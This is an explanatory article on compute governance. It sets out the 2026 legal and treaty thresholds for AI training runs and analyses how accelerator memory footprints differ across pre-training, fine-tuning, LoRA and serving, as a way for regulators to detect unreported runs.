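# Using hardware memory footprints to detect unreported large AI training runs

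## Why regulators want to know what AI chips are doing

Detecting AI training from memory footprints is a proposed way to enforce rules on large AI models. An enforcer (a government agency, a treaty inspector, or a cloud company acting for one of them) would look at how much memory a group of AI chips is using, what fills it, and how the contents change over time. Together with other signs, this can indicate whether the chips are training a new model or only running an existing one. Such checks attract interest because several statutes and one detailed treaty draft attach duties to AI models or training runs above a given size, but regulators mostly rely on developers to tell them that a run has happened.

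### Training, serving and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the network text or other data, measures the error in its output, calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce that error, moves them all slightly, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The first and usually largest stage, on broad general data, is called pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it can change all the parameters or only a small added set. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters.

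All of this work runs on accelerators, chips built for AI arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPUs. Each accelerator has its own fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A model must mostly stay in HBM while it is being trained or served. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The largest models need far more, so developers split them across many accelerators linked by fast cables. A job's memory footprint is how much HBM it uses, what it stores there, and how both change as the job runs.

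The usual legal measure of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that it uses. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The standard estimate of this total is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also uses this estimate. Roughly two of the six operations produce the model's output, and the other four calculate the corrections to its parameters. The formula implies that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, processed between 15 and 16 trillion tokens.

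Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed in a low-precision number format take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, about 1,200 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, and about 12,000 would reach 10^26 in the same time.

### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total matches the most advanced models, and it classifies such a model as having "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or the provider learning that it will. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the notice contains the provider's estimate of the compute used and the estimation method. Providers must also keep technical documentation,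 including compute and energy figures, and hand it over on request. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which exempts nearly all fine-tuning.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These are serious powers against a company the Commission is already looking at, but they do much less to help it find a model that nobody has reported to it.

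California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The transparency report is due at release, so a developer does not have to notify anyone merely because it starts or finishes a training run.

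One provision of SB 53 bears on detection. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. In doing so, the department must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model falls under them. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which never became law, dealt more directly with hardware. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers and to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model.

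Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act requires developers to file disclosures, publish risk management documents and report safety incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it shares some key definitions with the Californian law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a frontier safety law.

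There is no federal statute, but the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced on 23 July 2026, would cover developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes its main elements as incident reports, independent audits, ongoing safety assessments, and authority for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is still changing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported in late November that a rewrite would leave stronger state laws in force.

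The United States once required developers to report large training runs to the government. Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 until its rescission in January 2025, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. The order also required reporting of large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the threshold for a cluster as a capacity above 10^20 operations per second combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That capacity is about 100,000 H100s at the chip's rated half-precision speed, so the cluster rule covered only the largest sites.

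Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires anyone to monitor chips, and New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027, also relies on disclosures and reports by developers. Ansari, who compares the EU Act, the American order and Britain's voluntary testing scheme, finds that all three depend on compute figures from developers, with no independent technical way to check that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. California's and New York's laws work the same way. This may be good enough for a handful of large companies that announce their models anyway and have lawyers to make sure they comply, but it offers little against a developer who wants to stay unknown.

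### A stricter proposal

The most detailed draft of a verification regime comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report it before starting, disclose code and data, and wait for written approval from on-site inspectors. The treaty would also ban fine-tuning above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models that exist when it takes effect. The reasoning is that a treaty cannot stop people from using the many strong models that are already free to download, but it might stop them from making large improvements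 to those models.

These limits are well below the current legal ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is above the level the treaty would ban but below the EU's threshold. No government backs the draft, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. The draft is relevant here because it sets out what a verifier would need to find out, and at what scale.

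The draft would also require governments to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100. A parallel limit on accelerator memory is set at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each government would file a register of its chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnections, and update it at least every 90 days. The threshold of 16 follows from the FLOP limits. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a hobbyist is unlikely to own one. Rahman disputes that the threshold is safe, since a developer could link many small clusters over the internet.

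### Why locating the chips is not enough

Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw a lot of power, give off heat, and show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If a site is large enough to train a frontier model in one place, it is therefore easier to establish that the chips exist than what they are doing.

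A register of AI chips doesn't show how they are being used, because the same accelerators can train a model one week and serve it the next. Suppose a government has registered a site with 100,000 H100s whose owner says that it only serves existing models. At the per-chip speed Scher and colleagues assume for sixteen chips, the whole site could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours. A tenth of the chips could do the same amount of computation in under twelve days. The register would remain accurate throughout, and the site would look the same in satellite images.

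The research literature treats locating AI chips and checking what they are doing as two tasks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) has one chapter on verifying where AI chips are and another on verifying that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem somewhat differently, into checking that operators' declarations of how they use computing power are true and ruling out undeclared uses, which could take place in hidden data centres or in spare capacity at known ones. In this scheme, satellite images only supplement six stronger layers of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

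One approach for known data centres is what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator logs what every chip did, and the verifier independently confirms the entries, to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At the 100,000-chip site, 10^25 FLOP is about 0.3 percent of what the machines could do in a year, so the verifier would have to account for nearly everything else. With a check that directly separated training from serving, the verifier would rely on the log much less.

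Being able to tell what chips are doing would also affect how much ordinary AI use a treaty could allow. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chips may keep serving existing models as long as inspectors can tell that they are doing nothing else. If no method gives enough assurance of this, the operator must switch the chips off. The draft's list of possible methods includes inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, functions built into the chips, and reruns of declared work. The list does not name memory readings, but it is open-ended, and functions built into the chips could supply them.

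### Tenants and operators

How far anyone can trust a reading depends on who controls the machine that produces it. There are two quite different cases.

In the first, the regulator is scrutinizing a tenant, a customer who rents accelerators from a cloud company. The tenant chooses the software that runs on the machines, but the provider owns the building, the power meters and the network switches. The provider also already records which chips each customer has and for how long, for billing and maintenance. If the provider helps the regulator, the tenant has limited ways to interfere with what the provider sees. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring deployable today where everyone cooperates, but notes that researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

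In the second case, the operator, who runs the whole facility, is under scrutiny. The operator might be an AI company with its own data centre or, in the treaty setting, a state. It controls both the work being measured and the software that reports the readings, and may also control the chips' firmware and the meters. Scher and Thiergart write with a well-resourced government in mind, and they think it will probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measures such as power use alone. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code would help by giving the verifier correctly labelled examples of normal work on those machines. Otherwise the verifier needs people on site or instruments that the operator cannot alter undetected. Ansari argues for a standard like the one nuclear inspectors use, under which tampering can be possible as long as it leaves traces.

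A company that runs its own data centre under domestic law falls somewhere between a tenant and a hostile state. It controls the equipment, but its employees may disclose what it is doing, and a regulator can demand its files. A method that works well on tenants may fail completely against a hostile state, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which of the two it refers to.

A verifier can use several kinds of signal. Power meters show how hard the chips are working. Large training runs tend to draw high, steady power, but so do climate simulations and other scientific computing. Network traffic can help distinguish training from serving because, with the methods common in 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips. The verifier can compare these readings with records such as bills, chip-hours, job logs and the operator's own declarations. Memory use is more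 closely tied to the computation itself. Both training and serving have to hold the model's parameters in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but training normally has to hold a good deal of other data too, and the amount depends on how the developer trains.

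## How much memory training needs

Each cycle of training, called a step, has three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works back through the layers and calculates a gradient for each parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter changed. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters. Serving needs only the forward pass, so nearly all the extra memory in training comes from the backward pass and the optimizer.

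### Sixteen bytes per parameter

The memory a number takes depends on its format. FP32 uses 4 bytes and is accurate to about seven decimal digits. BF16 uses 2 bytes and is accurate to only two or three, but accelerators calculate with it much faster. Large runs usually use mixed-precision training, in which the forward and backward passes use mostly 16-bit numbers and the optimizer works in FP32.

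The standard memory count for this method comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper about fitting larger models onto existing chips. *ZeRO* assumes an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every parameter. One is the average of recent gradients, which smooths out noise between batches. The other is the average of their squares, which Adam uses to take smaller steps where gradients are large. The count, with totals for a model of 70 billion parameters, is as follows.

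| Item | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights (the parameters), 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| High-precision copy of the weights, FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of gradients, FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Average of squared gradients, FP32 | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The high-precision (FP32) copy is necessary because a single update is often tiny compared with the weight it changes. If the software applied updates directly to 16-bit weights, rounding would erase many of them. Instead, it applies each update to the FP32 copy, then makes new 16-bit weights from that copy for the next step.

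The total of 1,120 GB would fill 14 chips with 80 GB each, while the working weights alone would fit on two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists NVIDIA's newer B200 with 192 GB, so six would be enough. Neither count leaves much room for the additional memory a real run needs. According to Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide based on more than 4,000 training experiments, NVIDIA's basic software takes another 1 to 2 GB on each chip. Some memory is also wasted because the free space is in pieces too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw jobs run out of memory with over 30 percent of it still free.

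Mixed precision does not reduce the 16 bytes per parameter. Hugging Face points out that training entirely in FP32 also takes 16 bytes: 4 for the weights, 4 for the gradients and 8 for Adam's averages. Developers use mixed precision because it is faster and reduces the memory taken up by activations.

### Activations

Activations are the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass. The software keeps them because it needs them to calculate gradients in the backward pass. Their size depends on how much text a chip is processing as well as on the model. Hugging Face gives this estimate, in bytes, for mixed-precision training:

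activation memory = L × s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h)

Here L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens in a sequence, b the number of sequences processed together, h the model's width (how many numbers represent each token), and a the number of attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. The term 5as/h arises because basic software stores scores for every pair of tokens, so this part of the memory grows with the square of the sequence length.

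The formula gives about 520 GB for a model with about 70 billion parameters, 80 layers, a width of 8,192 and 64 heads, training on one sequence of 4,096 tokens. Most training software now uses FlashAttention, which recalculates the pair scores during the backward pass instead of storing them. This reduces the figure to about 90 GB. If the software keeps only the 16-bit input to each layer and recalculates everything else, the figure for the same model and text falls to about 5 GB. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that recalculation adds about 33 percent more computation.

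Measured memory use also grows with the amount of text processed at once. In *FORGE*, Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on one NVIDIA H200 with 141 GB of memory. With their own method, peak memory was 48.4 GB when the chip processed 512 tokens at once and 99.8 GB when it processed 8,192. At 16,384 tokens, the chip ran out of memory.

A large run may process several million tokens per step, far more than would fit on the chips. The software divides each batch into micro-batches, processes them in turn, adds up their gradients, and then updates the parameters once. Only one micro-batch's activations have to be in memory at a time, although some ways of splitting a model across chips require several. Hugging Face advises developers to increase the micro-batch size until the chip runs out of memory, then stay just below that point. A developer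 who follows this advice will nearly fill the chips' memory whether the model is large or small.

### What recent practice changes

Sixteen bytes per parameter is a convention; some runs use more and others less. Some developers add up gradients in FP32 because 16-bit sums lose accuracy over many micro-batches. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) notes that Meta did this for Llama 3, so the older formula needs changing. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (2025) counts 18 bytes, with FP32 gradients replacing the 16-bit ones, so an 8-billion-parameter model takes 144 GB before activations. Hugging Face counts 20 bytes for software that keeps gradients in both formats.

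Other developers have found ways to use less. *Memory*, by the blogger ezyang, works through the case of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers kept Adam's two averages in BF16 but used FP32 for gradients and for the high-precision weights. With the working weights included, this comes to 14 bytes per parameter, or about 9.4 terabytes for the model's 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in FP8, a format that takes one byte. This didn't reduce the memory for the working weights, because chips of the H100's generation need the FP8 weights in two different layouts, and two one-byte copies take as much room as one BF16 copy. Most of the saving from FP8 came from storing activations in it.

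Kukreja and colleagues compared several lower-memory methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, using 16-bit formats throughout and one sequence of 512 tokens. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, peaked at 62.0 GB, about half of what the 16-byte count gives. A version of AdamW that stores the averages in 8 bits took 45.4 GB. GaLore, which compresses gradients before the optimizer uses them, took 37.2 GB. AdaLomo took 23.6 GB. It keeps summaries of the squared gradients for rows and columns of parameters, and discards gradients as soon as it has used them. The working weights alone take about 16 GB, so AdaLomo's footprint is not far above the minimum for serving the model.

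Saving memory often slows training. A step took 167 milliseconds with AdamW, 316 with the 8-bit version and 633 with AdaLomo. But the method that Kukreja and colleagues propose uses less memory than AdamW and is faster, at 48.4 GB and 110 milliseconds. It updates each block of weights while its gradients are still in the chip's registers, so the gradients never reach HBM. To check the results, they pre-trained a language model from scratch, but it had just 124 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence that a developer would trust the method with an expensive run.

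*BitSparse* (2026) gives the lowest estimate here, 4 bytes per parameter. It assumes BF16 throughout, no stored gradients, and the Muon optimizer, which keeps only one average per parameter. Avoiding stored gradients is hard in a large run because, as ezyang explains, a developer who splits a batch into micro-batches has to keep the gradients in memory while they add up. Storing them in 16 bits would raise the total to 6 bytes per parameter.

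| Method | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters | H100s filled | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, gradients in both 16-bit and FP32 | 20 | 1,400 GB | 18 | Hugging Face |
| Adam, FP32 gradients | 18 | 1,260 GB | 16 | *Arctic Long Sequence Training* |
| Adam, 16-bit gradients | 16 | 1,120 GB | 14 | Rajbhandari and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3's method | 14 | 980 GB | 13 | ezyang |
| AdamW, all 16-bit | 8 | 560 GB | 7 | Kukreja and colleagues |
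| Muon, all 16-bit, no stored gradients | 4 | 280 GB | 4 | *BitSparse* |

The conventional method is still in use. *RPEG* (November 2026), a paper on training reasoning models, assumes BF16 weights and FP32 Adam averages, much as Rajbhandari and colleagues did seven years earlier. A verifier could reasonably expect a developer with nothing to hide to use between 12 and 20 bytes per parameter, but should not assume that a developer concealing a training run needs at least 12.

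### Moving data off the chip

Developers can also "offload" data to host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor. It is cheaper and more plentiful than HBM but much slower to access. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021) offloaded data to both host memory and solid-state drives. At the time, a 100-billion-parameter model needed 64 GPUs just to hold its weights, gradients and optimizer data.

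DeepSpeed's *Memory Requirements*, the documentation for a widely used training library, gives an example with 2.85 billion parameters on eight GPUs. Each GPU needs 15.93 GB before activations, or 5.31 GB if the optimizer's data is in host memory. The lower figure is two bytes per parameter, the size of the working weights. Applied Compute used a similar arrangement for Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The GPUs held BF16 weights, and host memory held the FP32 copy, the gradients and the optimizer's averages. If only parameters are counted, chips in such a run hold about as much data as chips serving the same model, though the activations still differ.

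In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) went further and kept the weights in host memory too. Their software sends one layer at a time to the GPU and deletes it after use. In one test they added layers to a model, growing it from 7.6 billion to 43 billion parameters, and the memory set aside on the GPU stayed at 3.83 GB. Host memory grew from 115 GB at 10.9 billion parameters to 418 GB at 43 billion. They also trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory. A verifier who read only the GPU's memory could not tell how large these models were.

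Host memory and speed both limit offloading. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes training a 129-billion-parameter model on servers with about 1,937 GiB of usable host memory each. FP32 weights, FP32 gradients and two FP32 averages for that model would take about 1,922 GiB, leaving almost nothing for the rest of the job. Speed is the greater limit for large runs. Yuan and colleagues sustained about 250 trillion operations per second on one chip with a 32-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP would take 15 months and 10^24 FLOP more than a century. A forbidden run would still need hundreds or thousands of chips, and Yuan and colleagues designed and tested their system for one.

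### Why one chip's reading does not give the model's size

In a large run, no chip holds the whole model. The simplest way to use many chips is replication, also called data parallelism, in which each chip or group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The copies average their gradients before each update. If every copy includes the full sixteen bytes per parameter, most of the cluster's memory holds duplicates.

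Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced a method that removes the duplicates by sharding, in which each chip stores a fraction of the data and fetches the rest from other chips as needed. A developer can shard only the optimizer's data (including the FP32 weights), the optimizer's data and the gradients, or everything. The table applies their formulas to a model with P = 7.5 billion parameters on N = 64 chips.

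| What the chips divide among themselves | Bytes on each chip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16P | 120 GB |
| Optimizer data | 4P + 12P/N | 31.4 GB |
| Optimizer data and gradients | 2P + 14P/N | 16.6 GB |
| Optimizer data, gradients and weights | 16P/N | 1.9 GB |

A reading from one of these chips could therefore differ by a factor of 64 for the same model. Models of very different sizes can also produce the same reading. For example, about 17.5 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer data could be one chip's share of a 70-billion-parameter model sharded across 64 chips, or the total for a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

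Developers also split the model itself. They can put different layers on different chips (pipeline parallelism), divide the arithmetic within a layer across chips (tensor parallelism), or, in models built from many specialized blocks called experts, put different experts on different chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with 80 GB of memory each. ezyang estimates that without any splitting or recalculation, the job would need more than a hundred times the memory of one H100. Layer splitting, expert splitting, sharded optimizer data, recalculated activations and 8-bit formats together reduce the memory needed per chip enough to leave about 18 GB free on each.

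The total memory used across a cluster depends on how many copies of the model it holds, so adding up the readings from every chip is not enough to work out the model's size. For example, if a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s and shards one copy across every chip, the weights, gradients and optimizer data take 1.1 GB per chip and 1.12 terabytes in all. If the developer instead makes 64 copies, each split over 16 chips, they take 70 GB per chip and nearly 72 terabytes in all.

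A cluster's total memory limits how large a model it can train. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of HBM in total, and Rahman recommends registering clusters above that level. They could hold at most 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, or 320 billion at 4 bytes each, with no room left for activations. Offloading raises the limit further, so a verifier would need to know how much host memory the servers have. For a cluster of thousands of chips, the limit is in the trillions of parameters, which rules out very few models.

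### How memory use changes during a run

Memory use also follows a pattern over time, which provides some of the information that its level does not. It jumps when the job starts and the software loads the weights. Hugging Face's recordings show that the first training step differs from later ones, because the software is still setting up its memory and the optimizer's averages appear only after that step. Usage then reaches a plateau that can last for weeks if nothing interrupts the run.

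Memory use repeatedly rises and falls above the plateau. Activations build up during the forward pass. During the backward pass, the software deletes them layer by layer while gradients take their place, and the optimizer then uses the gradients before the next step begins. The shape of this cycle depends on the software. When Kukreja and colleagues recorded memory use through a single step with an efficient version of AdamW, it climbed to about 60 GB as gradients accumulated and stayed there until the optimizer had finished. With their own method, memory use began to fall during the backward pass and never reached that peak.

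This cycle may not be visible from outside the job. *SignMuon* (2026), a paper on a low-memory optimizer, distinguishes three measurements: the memory a program's data occupies, the memory its software has reserved, and readings taken outside the program. PyTorch, the most common training software, usually keeps freed memory for reuse instead of returning it to the chip, so an outside reading can stay level while the memory occupied by data rises and falls by tens of gigabytes.

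Memory use can also change faster than a monitor samples it. Suppose 1,000 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model on 4 million tokens per step, with each copy of the model spread over 16 chips. At a typical speed, a step takes about four seconds. Each copy gets about 64,000 tokens per step, and if it processes them 4,096 at a time, its memory use rises and falls roughly every quarter of a second. A monitor that reads memory once a second would catch only scattered points on that curve.

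Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second. The measures they calculated included the change in memory use over the first 30 seconds and the time it took to level off. When separating training from serving, they ignored the absolute level of memory use so that their method would not depend on particular models or chips.

### From memory to FLOP

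The laws and the draft treaty set their limits in total FLOP, and a memory footprint contains no record of how long a run has lasted. There are two ways to estimate the total. The formula C = 6ND needs the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Memory gives at best a rough limit on N and no information about D, because the software discards each batch after using it. The other way is to start from the hardware:

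total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that goes into training arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 and recommends aiming for more than 40 percent utilisation. Llama 3.1-405B provides a rough check of the formula, because Meta published failure data for 54 days of its training on 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for those 54 days, compared with a reported total of 3.8 × 10^25 for the model.

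Now take 1,000 H100s running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. (The earlier chip counts for 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP assumed about two and a half times this speed per chip, because they used a lower-precision format and higher utilisation.) If the model has 70 billion parameters, C = 6ND implies that it has processed about 7.3 trillion tokens. The job would have passed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP on day 30, and if the developer lets it continue, it passes 10^25 FLOP after 293 days and about 24 trillion tokens. The weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 1,120 GB per copy throughout.

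Comparing memory between models can also be misleading, because a model that needs more memory can take far less computation to train. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and training one copy takes about 9.4 terabytes of memory by ezyang's count. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and needs 6.5 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, yet it took more than eleven times as much computation. The main reason is that DeepSeek-V3 uses only a few of its experts for any one token, or about 37 billion parameters. N in the formula counts only the parameters in use, although all 671 billion have to be in memory.

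A verifier who wants a FLOP figure therefore needs to know the number and type of chips, which a register could supply, and how heavily and for how long they were used. Memory readings can help with the duration if they show when a training job started and stopped. As Hugging Face explains, recalculating activations adds operations that C = 6ND leaves out, so a verifier who estimates computation from chip activity could overstate the training total by up to a third.

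A verifier can sometimes rule out a large training run without looking at memory, using only the number of chips, their peak speed and the time available. At 100 percent utilisation, which no real run achieves, 1,000 H100s could perform 7.7 × 10^24 BF16 operations in 90 days, which is too few for a 10^25 FLOP run. In FP8 the chip's peak speed doubles, which raises the maximum to 1.5 × 10^25. To rule out the run, the verifier would then need evidence that the chips were doing something else or were idle for part of the time.

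## How fine-tuning and serving differ from training in memory

If an operator claims that its chips are only serving a model, a verifier can compare the chips' memory use with what serving should need. The same 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB for training with the standard method. Serving it requires only 140 GB for the 16-bit weights, plus working space. Nearly all of that working space goes to the key-value cache, which can grow until the server uses as much memory as the training run.

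### The key-value cache

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. In every layer, the model turns each token into two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to look back at it. Keys and values don't change once the model has calculated them, so the server stores them instead of working them out again for every new token. The size of this cache is easy to calculate:

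bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × width of each head × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, storing 16-bit numbers, the formula gives 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB per token. (Such a model may have 64 attention heads in all, with groups of eight sharing one set of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would be eight times as large.)

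A conversation of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 1.3 GB, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB. A server would have to hold about 3 million tokens to fill the 980 GB gap between serving and training. That is about 730 of the shorter conversations or 30 of the longer ones, which is plausible for a busy service.

The cache needed for a given task also depends on the model and the software. *MEMENTO* (2026) describes training models to summarise blocks of their own reasoning, after which the server deletes the cache entries for the original text. This reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's peak cache from 2.71 GB to 1.48 GB. Even a verifier who knew how many requests a server had handled could therefore misjudge the cache needed by nearly a factor of two.

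### Memory reserved in advance

A server's memory reading often has little to do with how many people are using it. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, reserves memory for the whole cache when it starts, before any request arrives. It uses a technique called PagedAttention to divide the cache into small blocks and give each request more blocks as its text grows, so that requests can share the memory efficiently. A block holds 16 tokens by default, according to vLLM's documentation.

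By default, vLLM takes 90 percent of each chip's memory. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* explains that this share covers weights, activations and cache, and advises users to choose the largest value that runs stably. Eight H100s serving the 70-billion-parameter model would show about 576 GB in use at the default setting. Weights take 140 GB, leaving room for at most 1.3 million cached tokens. Memory use would be much the same at the busiest hour as with no users.

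vLLM reserves as much memory as it can for the cache, which surprises some users. In *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a user asked why a 7-billion-parameter model was taking about 23 GB, and this was the reason given. A start-up log in vLLM's *Performance tuning*, a guide for Intel's Gaudi accelerators, shows the cache alone taking 64 GiB of a 95 GiB device. On Amazon's Trainium chips, by contrast, the default in AWS's *determine_available_memory design* limits the cache to 30 percent of the memory budget. A verifier would have to know the chip and the software before treating any level of memory use as normal.

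Training jobs also tend to nearly fill their chips' memory, so total occupancy is weak evidence either way. It would be more informative to know how much of the reserved cache is in use. vLLM reports this separately, as a forum answer in *Interpret process_memory metrics available from /metrics endpoint* explains, but the tenant or operator controls the serving program that produces the figure.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

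Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so it needs the same 1,120 GB as pre-training, but it takes less time. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 18 hours on sixteen H100s at 40 percent utilisation. During those hours, the job's memory footprint may be indistinguishable from that of a much longer run on its first day.

Many developers avoid needing this much memory by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. For a layer that multiplies its input by a d × k weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the layer then uses W + BA. If W is 8,192 × 8,192, it has 67 million parameters, but with r = 16, A and B have only 262,144 between them. Adding such pairs to all the large matrices in a typical 70-billion-parameter model creates about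 0.2 billion trainable parameters.

At 16 bytes each, these take about 3.2 GB. The frozen weights still take 140 GB but need no gradients or optimizer data, so the total is about 143 GB before activations. LoRA still has to store activations, because the backward pass goes through the frozen layers to reach the added matrices. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, activations could add about 5 to 90 GB, depending on how much the software recalculates. At the low end, the total is 148 GB, which a server with the same weights would reach with 25,000 cached tokens, or six short conversations.

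Quantised variants need even less memory. They store the frozen weights in a compressed format, often 4 bits per parameter, and keep the added matrices at higher precision. The 70 billion weights then take about 35 GB, and the whole job could fit on one 80 GB chip, which is far less memory than serving the same model with 16-bit weights requires. Servers can use compressed weights too, so a verifier can't treat a small footprint as a sign of fine-tuning.

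| Job (70 billion parameters) | What fills memory | How it changes | What a verifier may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1,120 GB per copy for weights, gradients and optimizer data, plus activations | Rises at the start, then repeats a cycle of a few seconds or less for weeks or months | Gradients or optimizer data would show training; a high total alone would not |
| Full fine-tuning | The same | The same cycle, often for only hours or days | Weights are changing, but only the chips used and the duration show the scale |
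| LoRA | 140 GB of frozen weights (35 GB at 4 bits), about 3 GB of training data structures, plus activations | The same cycle, mostly from activations | Very little from the total; other signs of a backward pass are necessary |
| Serving | 140 GB of weights plus cache, often up to a preset share of the chip | Usually flat after start-up; use inside the reserved cache follows demand | Consistent with serving, but does not exclude training |

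### Reinforcement learning uses both

The table treats training and serving as separate jobs, but reinforcement learning combines them. The developer has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is the same work as serving, and adjusting the weights is ordinary training. Developers use this method heavily for models that reason at length.

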